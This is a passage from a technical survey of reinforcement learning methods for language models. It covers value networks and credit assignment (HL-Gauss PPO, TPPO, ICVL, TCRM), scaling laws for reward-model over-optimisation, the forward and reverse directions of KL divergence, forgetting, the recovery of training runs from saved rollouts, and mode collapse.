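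The three-token example shows the effect of VIMPO's choice. Beta is 0.2, and everything after the first token is treated as a single step that either succeeds or fails. Once training has fixed that later step, all three tokens nearly always lead to success, so their ordinary values are almost equal. VIMPO's ideal policy would therefore give A, B and C probabilities of 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05, close to the base model's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The penalised optimum gives them 0.42, 0.44 and 0.13, because success after A requires a much bigger departure from the base model. Over the whole response, VIMPO's ideal policy succeeds 98.1% of the time with 1.12 nats of divergence, slightly worse on both counts than the penalised optimum's 98.7% and 1.01 nats. This difference probably mattered little in VIMPO's experiments, where beta was only 0.0005 and the value targets were as far out of reach as OAPL's.

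### Whether the implied values are accurate

Like DPO, the methods that train on a whole response's total can fit their data and still assign credit to the wrong tokens. A direct check would compare the log ratios with success rates measured by restarting generation, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did for PPO's value networks. Cohen and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a shorter set of SPO runs. They used the search method from Phi-4 to find tokens where the chance of success changed sharply. They estimated that chance from ten continuations at each point checked, then trained the implied Q-values at the tokens they found towards the measured values.

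Labelling about 50,000 responses this way, a quarter of the training data, improved performance significantly. Adding the same continuations as ordinary training samples, with only their final rewards, gave no improvement over standard SPO. The gain from the extra targets suggests that the log ratios had not already encoded accurate values at those tokens, and that the final reward alone had not been enough for SPO to learn which tokens mattered.

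## More accurate value networks, 2026

Setting lambda near 0 makes it possible to evaluate each token separately, but only if the value network can identify which tokens raise the chance of success. In 2026, several groups tried to build such a network. Some changed how it learns from the final reward, and others gave it information that the policy doesn't have. With one of these methods, In-Context Value Learning, PPO worked best with lambda at 0, a setting that had previously made its training fail.

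### Predicting a range of outcomes

PPO's value network usually outputs one number and is trained with squared error. *Start Classifying* (2026) argues that this leaves the network badly calibrated, meaning that its predicted chances of success don't match the real ones. The network's predictions were too high for partial responses that usually went on to fail.

The proposed method, HL-Gauss PPO, changes only the output and loss of PPO's value network. It divides the range of rewards into 101 narrow bins, and the network predicts a probability for each. The training target is a small bell curve centred on the observed reward. V is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities, so a network that puts half its probability near 0 and half near 1 predicts 0.5.

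The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over five sets of competition problems. All methods with a value network used the same training recipe except for the target.

| Method | Accuracy, one attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.6 | 40.7 |
| DAPO, no value network | 16.0 | 42.3 |
| PPO, squared error | 15.9 | 38.5 |
| PPO, right/wrong classification | 15.5 | 45.7 |
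| PPO, nearest of 101 bins | 14.9 | 43.6 |
| PPO, nearest two of 101 bins | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 18.7 | 48.1 |

HL-Gauss PPO also led on questions that required web searches, scoring 47.1% against 44.9% for PPO and 43.6% for DAPO. Its gains on mathematics may partly reflect variation between training runs. When every reward is 0 or 1, the one-bin and two-bin targets are nearly identical, yet their scores differ by 2.7 points, almost as much as HL-Gauss PPO's 2.9-point lead over PPO on mathematics.

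The paper's main evidence for the diagnosis is that ordinary PPO gave failed responses an average advantage of −0.60 and successful ones only +0.23, while HL-Gauss PPO gave about −0.46 and +0.46. Equal sizes don't by themselves show that the value network is accurate, because a calibrated network's two averages should cancel out when weighted by how often each outcome occurs. They should therefore be equal in size only if half the responses succeed.

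A more direct test compared predictions with success rates measured from 256 continuations. On partial responses with less than a 50% chance of success, HL-Gauss reduced a squared-error measure of miscalibration from 0.296 to 0.121, so it made the network less optimistic. It's less clear that it helped the network distinguish good partial responses from bad ones. With lambda at 1, the advantages above imply that the old network predicted 0.77 on average in successful responses and 0.60 in failed ones. The new one predicted about 0.54 and 0.46, a smaller gap.

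### Predicting changes in value

Wang and colleagues were more concerned with whether a value network correctly predicts if the chance of success will rise or fall. They tested a standard PPO value network using 128 continuations at each of nine points in a response. It was right only about half the time, and its accuracy fell from 50.3% at the first checkpoint to 45.9% at the last. In one response, the model correctly wrote that sin² x = 0 and then falsely concluded that x = 0 was the only solution. The chance of success fell by 0.99, but the network predicted a rise of 0.04.

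They blame the standard design, in which the network predicts each prefix's value separately. Their method, TPPO, has the network output a change at every token and add it to a running total. The total is the log-odds of success, ln(V / (1 − V)), because Bayes' rule gives changes in log-odds a simple form:

log-odds after − log-odds before = ln(P(token | success) / P(token | failure))

In the toy example, "expand" is the next token in 44% of the responses that succeed and 13% of those that fail. The logarithm of the ratio of these two percentages is 1.19. Adding it raises the log-odds from 0.20 to 1.39, so V rises from 0.55 to 0.80.

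TPPO trains these totals with a right/wrong classification loss and needs no extra rollouts. Any sequence of values can be written as a running total, so the equation doesn't guarantee that the learned changes are correct. The design does change how the network learns, because each output affects every later prediction and the errors in all those predictions help correct it.

The next table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, after training with eight responses per prompt.

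| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| VAPO | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

TPPO also works with only one response per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group of responses to average. With one response, Qwen3-4B averaged 64.1 when trained with TPPO and 54.0 with PPO. On five programming tests with a 9-billion-parameter model, TPPO beat PPO by an average of 7 points.

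These gains are large for a network whose accuracy was still close to chance. When Wang and colleagues trained different value networks on the same fixed policy, TPPO's predicted the direction correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard network with the same classification loss. During full training, TPPO's network was 4 to 7 percentage points more accurate than PPO's at the last four checkpoints.

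Some of the benefit may come simply from limiting the value predictions. A standard value network can predict more than 1, and with lambda at 1 a successful response then gets a negative advantage. TPPO prevents this by converting its totals into probabilities. Ordinary PPO improved when given a classification loss and the same limits on its predictions, though TPPO still did better. VAPO's weak scores are another reason for caution, since it had clearly beaten DAPO in its own paper. The TPPO experiments used smaller models and capped training responses at 8,192 tokens, so they may not have suited VAPO's recipe.

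### Giving the value network extra information

A value network is needed only during training, so it can use inputs that the policy never receives, such as the correct answer to a problem, or other responses to the same prompt along with their rewards. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) calls such a network a *privileged value function*.

Once the prefix is known, the extra information must be independent of the token the policy chooses next, because subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the baseline is the same whichever token the policy picks. A reference answer meets this condition because it was fixed in advance, and so do responses sampled separately. The rest of the same response and an error message it triggers later don't meet it, because the next token influences both.

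A response's own reward is the worst input to give the value network, because the network would learn to copy it, predicting 1 at every token of a successful response and 0 at every token of a failed one. With lambda at 1, each advantage is the reward minus an identical prediction, which is zero. With lambda at 0, the advantages are also zero because the prediction never changes before the end. The policy would therefore learn nothing, even though the network's loss would be as low as possible.

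Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three kinds of task. On Sudoku, the value network received the completed grid. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, it received the answer. On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's inputs or outputs, it received the other three responses in the group and their rewards. Lambda was 1 throughout, so the extra information could only reduce noise.

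The privileged network led to higher rewards than an ordinary value network on every task, and higher rewards than a GRPO-style group average on every task that had a group to average. The largest improvement over the ordinary network was on Sudoku. A value network that can't see the solution has to work out much of it to judge a half-filled grid. The CodeIO result applies more widely, because other responses are available even when nobody knows the right answer.

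Their second method, TETHER, mixes two baselines:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other responses + ρ × V

TETHER starts with ρ at 0, when the value network is untrained, and after each batch adjusts ρ towards the mix that would have predicted the rewards best. It uses the new ρ only on later batches, because applying it to the batch it was fitted to would break the independence condition. TETHER beat the ordinary value network on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and formal mathematics proofs, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku.

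A side experiment suggests that the choice between a lambda of 0.95 and one of 1 is too coarse. On Reasoning Gym, lowering lambda from 1 to 0.999888 significantly improved training with both kinds of value network. At that setting, the final reward keeps a direct weight of about 40% in the first token's advantage, even in an 8,192-token response. Earlier comparisons, including DeepSeek's, had mostly tested 1 against values that removed nearly all of that weight.

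The experiments matched the number of rollouts but not the total computation, and a value network needs its own GPUs. The group average might have done better with the same hardware.

The three papers used different models and tests, so the gains below can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | Fault in the value network | Remedy | Compared with PPO | Compared with GRPO or DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
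| HL-Gauss PPO | Poor calibration | Smoothed classification targets | +2.9 points | +2.7 points |
| TPPO | Wrong direction of change | Running total of log-odds | +7.0 and +8.4 points | +6.2 and +7.4 points |
| Privileged value function | Too little information | Correct answer or other responses | Higher in all four settings | Higher in all three settings |

### In-Context Value Learning

*In-Context Value Learning* (ICVL), from Manvi and colleagues at UC Berkeley, also gives the value network other rollouts and their rewards, but goes further by using the network's predictions to judge individual tokens. It relies on a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

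Suppose a value network receives half a solution to an unfamiliar problem. If its input also shows that the rollouts ending in 12 earned a reward of 1 and those ending in 15 earned 0, it can infer that 12 is the right answer. It can also use the rewards of rollouts that took the same approach as the partial solution. The average reward across rollouts is a good estimate of V at the prompt, and the network has to estimate the values between the prompt and the end of the solution.

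The true value of a prefix depends only on the prefix and the policy, so the other rollouts don't change it. They help because the network can only estimate that value. This is also why the independence condition still matters when lambda is 0. The policy's update then depends directly on the network's predictions, and a network that met the condition and learned perfectly would predict the true value.

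Manvi and colleagues trained the network, a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, on three collections of mathematics problems with 32 rollouts per problem. It learned to predict each rollout's final reward from every position, using a right/wrong classification loss. Its loss on new competition problems fell by about 10% each time the number of rollouts it read doubled. Reading 32 rollouts also helped more than reading the correct answer, which shows what earns a reward but not how the policy behaves.

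The predictions were checked by sampling eight continuations from each of nine points in 16 responses. The table gives the average error in each third of a response.

| Value network | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| ICVL | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The middle is the hardest part to predict, and ICVL cut the error there by more than half. Manvi and colleagues describe these as squared errors. If so, the ordinary network was very poor, because always predicting 0.5 would have given a squared error of at most 0.25. The test was small, but individual responses were consistent with its results. In one, the predicted value dropped when the model wrote a wrong formula for counting permutations, well before it gave its answer.

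Another experiment gave the network the response it was judging, together with that response's reward. The network's training loss fell to zero, but its predictions on new responses did not correlate with those of the ICVL network. The correlation was 0.57 for a network given no extra information and 0.70 for one given the correct answer.

### Training with lambda at 0

Manvi and colleagues then used the network to train Qwen3-1.7B with PPO on 1,024 responses. The scores are accuracy percentages.

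| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.48 | 72.35 | 45.55 | 80.89 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 13.02 | 72.45 | 47.81 | 81.41 |
| DPO | 14.53 | 73.20 | 46.71 | 82.61 |
| GRPO | 18.96 | 79.60 | 58.05 | 84.95 |
| PPO, lambda 0.99 | 17.29 | 78.90 | 55.08 | 83.76 |
| PPO, lambda 0 | 11.46 | 71.50 | 47.81 | 80.38 |
| PPO with ICVL, lambda 0.99 | 16.56 | 79.75 | 57.42 | 83.53 |
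| PPO with ICVL, lambda 0 | 29.27 | 84.65 | 70.31 | 86.85 |

With lambda at 0, training with the ordinary value network barely improved the policy overall and made it worse on two of the four tests. ICVL gave the best result on every test. It beat GRPO by about three problems out of 30 on AIME 2025 and by 12 points on AMC 2023, an easier competition.

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, help to explain why the ordinary network failed. They derive a limit on how strongly errors in the value network can bias the policy's updates. When later rewards count in full, it depends on this factor for a response of H tokens:

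1 − lambda^(H − 1)

The factor is 0 when lambda is 1 and rises to 1 as lambda falls to 0. For a 500-token response, it's already practically 1 when lambda is 0.95. This is a worst case, derived under assumptions that large neural networks don't generally meet.

The lack of any clear gain with lambda at 0.99 is harder to explain. Manvi and colleagues say that this setting relies mostly on the final reward, so better values hardly matter. But the final reward's direct weight is only 1% at 460 tokens before the end of a response, and less for earlier tokens, so most advantages in a long response would still depend on the value network.

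Another possibility is that a lambda of 0.99 spreads credit over roughly the next 100 tokens. This would average out some of an ordinary network's errors but also blur the precise credit that ICVL provides. Results for lambdas between 0 and 0.99 would help settle the question.

The comparison with GRPO is also uneven, because Manvi and colleagues did not give GRPO the same number of rollouts. For PPO, the 1,024 responses came from different prompts, chosen because each had both right and wrong answers among its rollouts. The ICVL network could take up to 31 other rollouts per prompt as input, so the method may have drawn on about 32,000 scored rollouts for those prompts alone, in addition to the large offline set used to train the network. More data doesn't automatically help, however, since rejection-sampling fine-tuning had access to all the offline data and reached only 13.02 on AIME.

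The experiments cover only one small model and mathematics problems with right/wrong rewards. The value network was also fixed, and its predictions for the 1,024 responses were computed once, before training. In a longer run, those predictions would become outdated as the policy changed. Updating them would require collecting new groups of rollouts and perhaps retraining the network. Reading the groups also takes a lot of compute, since 32 rollouts of 2,000 tokens each would fill a 64,000-token context.

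The results are still the strongest evidence that a value network can replace the final reward in judging single tokens. VinePPO had already shown that accurate values help when judging whole reasoning steps, but it had to sample new continuations from every step to estimate them.

### One model for reward and value in RLHF

RLHF with a reward model presents a different problem, because there is no program to check the answer. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains the reward model so that its scores for unfinished responses, normally little more than noise, mean something. The method, *Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling* (TCRM), adds two terms to the usual preference loss:

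loss = preference loss + 0.01 × Σ (score now − final score)² + 0.1 × Σ (score now − next score)²

The sums cover the tokens of both responses in a pair. In each squared term, the later score is a fixed target during training. The first term trains every score to predict the final one, as a value network's target does when lambda is 1. The second, a form of bootstrapping, keeps neighbouring scores close. Neither term needs new labels or a change to the network's design.

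Nikulkov tested the models on the first half of each response in a preference pair. A standard reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B gave the preferred response the higher score 51.1% of the time, and TCRM raised this to 84.7%. Accuracy on complete responses barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.5%. The gain on half-responses was much smaller for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 52.3% to 57.6%. In one example, TCRM's score dropped sharply when a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8.

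TCRM can also serve as PPO's value network because its scores already predict the final reward. Nikulkov tried keeping it frozen, which removes the separate value network, and also tried adding a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| | Ordinary PPO | TCRM with LoRA | Frozen TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak GPU memory (GB) | 75.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
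| Time per training step (seconds) | 66.4 | 67.7 | 54.1 |

Frozen TCRM reduced memory use by 27% and step time by 19%. A separate reward model scored its policy about as high as ordinary PPO's, and its KL divergence was 26% lower. Gemini 3 Pro judged the LoRA version against ordinary PPO on 1,000 prompts. It chose the LoRA version's response 33.7% of the time and ordinary PPO's 34.3%, and the remaining results were ties or depended on the order of the responses. The LoRA version took slightly longer per step than ordinary PPO, so this comparison did not test the version that saved time.

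TCRM's scores are only approximate predictions because they reflect how responses in the preference data tended to continue, whereas PPO needs predictions of how the current policy would continue. On half-responses, the accuracy of a TCRM model trained on one preference dataset also fell from 84.6% on that dataset to 71.1% on a second and 58.0% on a third, though its accuracy on complete responses fell as well.

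The PPO runs used a lambda of 1, so they don't show whether TCRM is accurate enough to judge single tokens. But for developers who already use PPO with a reward model, the memory saving removes one of the main reasons to drop the value network.

### The case against a separate value network

Other researchers doubt that training needs a separate network to supply token-level credit. Kang and colleagues argue that using one makes the policy's training sensitive to the network's quality and to how the two models adapt to each other. *ProbePO* (2026) measures credit by sampling at only a few points in each response, then adjusts GRPO's advantages around those points while keeping each response's average advantage the same. ProbePO beat GRPO across three models and six benchmarks, and was still more accurate when both had the same training time. It also beat VinePPO on all six benchmarks with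 76% less training time.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) makes the more general claim that PPO and GRPO updates already carry information about value, even when no network predicts it. The argument concerns the *value gradient*, which describes how expected future reward would change if the model's internal state changed slightly.

The argument starts with an idealised system in which every step from the internal state to the reward is smooth. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change a network's weights, would then pass a signal backwards from the reward. Averaged over many runs, that signal would equal the value gradient.

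Text breaks this chain because choosing a token is a jump from one discrete option to another. But a transformer has another route. Through attention, later positions read the internal states of earlier ones directly, so backpropagation can still pass a signal back. Asadulaev and colleagues derive a limit on what is lost at each token, proportional to

√(entropy / ln(vocabulary size))

where entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. It's zero when the policy is certain. Since language models are nearly certain of many tokens, they argue, most of the signal survives.

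The argument may help explain why GRPO works as well as it does, but it doesn't show that GRPO assigns credit accurately. The limit is loosest where the policy is uncertain, which is often where the choice of token matters. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so backpropagation has no separate measure of how much each token contributed to the reward. The same route through attention exists in ordinary next-token training, including fine-tuning on filtered samples, so it can't by itself explain why one method does better than another.

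Asadulaev and colleagues tested the idea on 20 pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. They predicted each checkpoint's gain from GRPO by combining the estimated strength of the signal with a measure of how much the reward could still improve. The rank correlation with the actual gain was about 0.60. But the task was to copy one of four labels, and the reward was the probability of the correct label. Each answer was only one token long, so there was no credit to divide among tokens, and the experiment doesn't test the hypothesis on the long responses for which researchers built these value networks.

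## How far training moves a model from its base, measured up to 2026

More accurate values help a policy earn more reward, but that can make the policy worse when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, because a policy that drifts far enough from the base model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers usually measure this drift by KL divergence, and they have tested how well it predicts a fall in quality or the loss of old skills.

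### Over-optimising a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues had seen human approval fall under heavy optimisation, but measuring that fall closely takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO with no KL penalty.

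The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. If a were 0.6 and b 0.15, the gain from best-of-n would peak at 4 nats and fall to zero at 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

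PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Best-of-n only selects among the base model's own responses, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the previous policy, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may not increase the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and PPO eventually reached a higher gold score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that, for a given divergence, best-of-n often beats KL-penalised reinforcement learning on win rate.

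Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. By that standard, Q♯'s low divergence on mathematics is not by itself evidence of better text.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score at a given divergence was about the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on PPO's settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, and that the PPO curve fits them too when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements.

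### How much drift the preference data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit assumes that quality is normally distributed and that the base model's choice of response does not depend on quality.

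The first part holds because the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K), so 2 nats can raise quality by at most two standard deviations and 8 nats by at most four. The second part applies however far the policy moves. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of n normal draws averages at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean.

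The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy they found the best gain from choosing among up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest proxy, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that gain and ln M for 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better, while √M accounted for only 80.3%. With the larger proxies, the advantage of √(ln M) was clearer.

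These experiments selected or reweighted base-model responses without training a policy, so they don't test whether PPO follows the same law. The formula also gives a ceiling that levels off, and it doesn't predict the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

A developer who wants to hold the divergence at a target can adjust beta during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives their rule, which raises beta by a small fraction when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. The training library TRL has since removed this rule, and another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed beta of 0.05.

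### The two directions of KL

The KL divergence between a policy and a target depends on which one's responses are averaged over. *Forward KL* averages over the target's responses, so it is large when the policy rarely produces responses that the target often produces. *Reverse KL* averages over the policy's responses, so it is large when the policy often produces responses that the target rarely produces.

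The table adapts an example from Kruszewski and colleagues. A prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer. The base model gives each a probability of about a third. With beta at 0.2, the penalised optimum gives each correct answer a probability of 49.8% and the wrong one 0.3%.

| Policy | A | B | Wrong | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 1.29 |
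| Mostly A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Nearly always B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1.65 | 0.81 |

The base model ranks first under forward KL because it covers both peaks, even though it is wrong a third of the time. It ranks last under reverse KL, below even the policy that gives A almost no probability. A policy flexible enough to match the target would score zero on both, so the choice between them matters when the policy can't match the target or training stops before it does.

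Fine-tuning on filtered samples from the base model minimises forward KL to its target, while maximising reward with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL. The difference is clearest for a single round of filtering. In later rounds the samples come from the current policy, and training on the successful ones becomes a form of REINFORCE. That fits Xiong and colleagues' results with RAFT++, whose policy lost much of its variety by around iteration 100.

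Kruszewski and colleagues tested a method that uses a parameter, α, to interpolate between the two directions. It samples from the current policy and gives each correct response a weight of (target probability / policy probability)^(1 − α), minus a constant. With α at 0, the forward direction, a correct response gets double weight if its policy probability is half its target probability. With α near 1, all correct responses get nearly the same weight, as in REINFORCE. The table shows results on 200 Lean problems, with the variety of lemmas used in the proofs measured as entropy.

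| Method | Solved in 1 attempt (%) | Solved in 256 attempts (%) | Variety of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, beta 0 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, beta 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

Moving towards forward KL lowered single-attempt accuracy by about ten points but left the model able to solve 13 or 14 more problems given many attempts. GRPO with a strong KL penalty performed almost the same as α = 0, solving only two fewer problems at 256 attempts. Changing the direction of KL and strengthening the KL penalty (a larger beta) are therefore two ways to give up single-attempt accuracy in order to solve more problems over many attempts. The experiment did not include ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which can overfit to its fixed pool of samples.

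### Drift and forgetting

Reinforcement learning can preserve more of what a model knew than supervised fine-tuning does, even though fitting samples covers the target distribution and reinforcement learning concentrates on part of it. Lambert's explanation is that a pretrained model's distribution has many peaks, most of them for other tasks. Supervised training stretches the distribution to cover the new data wherever it lies, which can pull probability away from old skills. Reinforcement learning can shift a nearby peak and leave the rest alone.

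In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost much less performance on those benchmarks than the supervised models.

To find out why, they used a small network that they could train to completion. It learned to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, with any even digit accepted as a label for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Changes in the network's weights accounted for at most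 58%.

This measure averages over the base model's outputs. Averaging over the trained model's outputs, as the usual KL penalty does, accounted for 93%. The figure for the language models was 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the weaker fit to noise in the measurements.

On the digit task, the researchers worked out which correct labels would move the network least, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. This balance depended on the distribution the network learned, not on the training method.

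In a further test on the science questions, a model trained only on its own correct answers, filtered from fresh samples as it learned, behaved much like one trained with GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO, also learned from failures but used text from outside sources, and it caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The advantage therefore came from using the model's own samples instead of outside text, with little contribution from failed samples. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses more KL than best-of-n, but this doesn't contradict the result, since best-of-n also uses the model's own samples.

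Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with pass/fail rewards, policy gradients converge to the always-correct policy nearest the starting point, but the proof needs conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. Dymetman gives a counterexample using the three-token model described earlier. Across eight random base models, training with beta at 0.02 made the policy correct 99.6% of the time on average but left it 5.9 nats from the filtered distribution in forward KL. The closest policy of the same form was 0.95 nats away, though it was correct only 43% of the time.

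Nobody has yet explained how drift during training on a new task damages old skills, and KL divergence may predict forgetting well without causing it. The experiments also used models much smaller than the largest ones.

### Recovering a training run from its rollouts

In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved the rollouts that developers usually discard after each update. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 1,000 steps with MaxRL, a method similar to GRPO that gives extra weight to prompts the policy rarely solves. Each step produced 4,096 rollouts. They then trained the original base model on the saved rollouts by ordinary next-token prediction, with one update per batch in the original order. This second training used no rewards and included both right and wrong answers.

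It followed the original run closely. The accuracy gap, averaged over all of training and over different numbers of attempts, ranged from 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500 to 1.1 on AIME 2025. The table gives the gap at the end of training, in percentage points. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles.

| Test | Base model | All batches, in order | Last batch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
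| AIME 2025 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Knights and Knaves | 71.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Wrong answers in the samples do no harm because the student is learning to match the distribution of the policy that generated them. Next-token training on a policy's unfiltered samples minimises the forward KL divergence from that policy to the student. Each batch therefore moves the student towards the policy that generated it, and the student stays about one step behind the original run.

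Repeating the reinforcement learning updates on the same saved responses improved accuracy on MATH-500 at first, but accuracy then fell almost to zero by step 100. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only while the policy trains on its own samples. Once the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses, the baseline pushes it further away, and the error grows. Correcting for this difference with probability ratios delayed the collapse until about step 600.

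The order of the batches mattered a great deal. In reverse order, the student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the student reached text from the earliest policies. In shuffled order, accuracy levelled off below that of the original run.

Training on the last batch alone was not always enough. A 360-million-parameter model trained this way was still 5.2 points behind on GSM8K, and needed the last 50 batches to get within a point. Replaying all the batches in order also recovered the final performance of GRPO and RLOO runs.

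The result suggests that next-token training is not what limits filtering. It could capture the gains of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps from 0.1% of the responses, once those responses came from a better policy. A single round of filtering has no better policy to sample from, because it can copy only the base model's own successes. Sampling again from each improved model provides one, which is a reason to prefer several rounds of filtering to a single very large round.

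These results don't show that training can do without rewards, because the student copied a policy that the original run had trained using scores for about four million responses. Sheng and colleagues did not test whether filtering samples from the base model would have found equally good responses. Per-token values could still make the search for good responses faster, but MaxRL, GRPO and RLOO use no value network, so these experiments don't measure any speedup.

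### Whether PPO's update causes collapse

Turner and Einhorn (2023) argue in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that the advantage itself drives a policy to produce only a few outputs. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The model starts with a 50% probability of each and a value estimate, V, of 0. After each attempt, V becomes the reward just received.

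The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1, which raises its probability to 73%. "Party" then has an advantage of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 82%, and V drops to 0.5. A second "party" has an advantage of zero and changes nothing, but the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5, which raises its probability to 88%. Training can keep raising the probability of "wedding" indefinitely, even though the model learned long ago how good each word is.

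They propose subtracting the chosen word's Q-value, instead of V, to calculate the advantage. Once the Q-values are correct, every advantage is zero and training stops. In this example, it stops with "wedding" at 62%, the same optimum that a KL penalty with a beta of 1 would give, although no KL penalty is used.

Their own test gave mixed results. A tiny transformer played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its past moves. PPO immediately learned the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. The modified version kept a mixture of moves, but its results varied between runs and it may have been drifting towards choosing at random.

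One commenter replied that V swings because of how the example estimates it, and that a correctly computed advantage doesn't oscillate. Turner answered that the modified update converges even with that crude estimate. The algebra supports the commenter's view of the cause, since collapse can happen without the swings. If "wedding" has probability p, the exact V is 0.5 + 0.5p, and the advantage of "wedding" is 0.5(1 − p), which stays positive until p reaches 1.

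*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the training objective. Maximising average reward means always writing "wedding", and a KL penalty only counteracts this tendency. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, which would leave "wedding" at two-thirds and "party" at one-third.

However, the objective can't explain collapse among equally good answers, and the update contributes to it. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 40% and 20%, and is wrong the rest of the time. V is 0.6, so both answers have an advantage of 0.4. If each answer has its own raw score, an average policy-gradient step raises that score in proportion to probability times advantage, which is 0.16 for the first and 0.08 for the second. The more likely answer therefore becomes even more likely relative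 to the other, even though the values are exact. Filtering would keep the ratio of their probabilities at two to one.

Other commenters doubted that collapse is always bad, since a model choosing between saving a life and committing murder should settle on one answer. Turner also came to think that RLHF was less responsible for collapse in language models than was assumed in the original argument.

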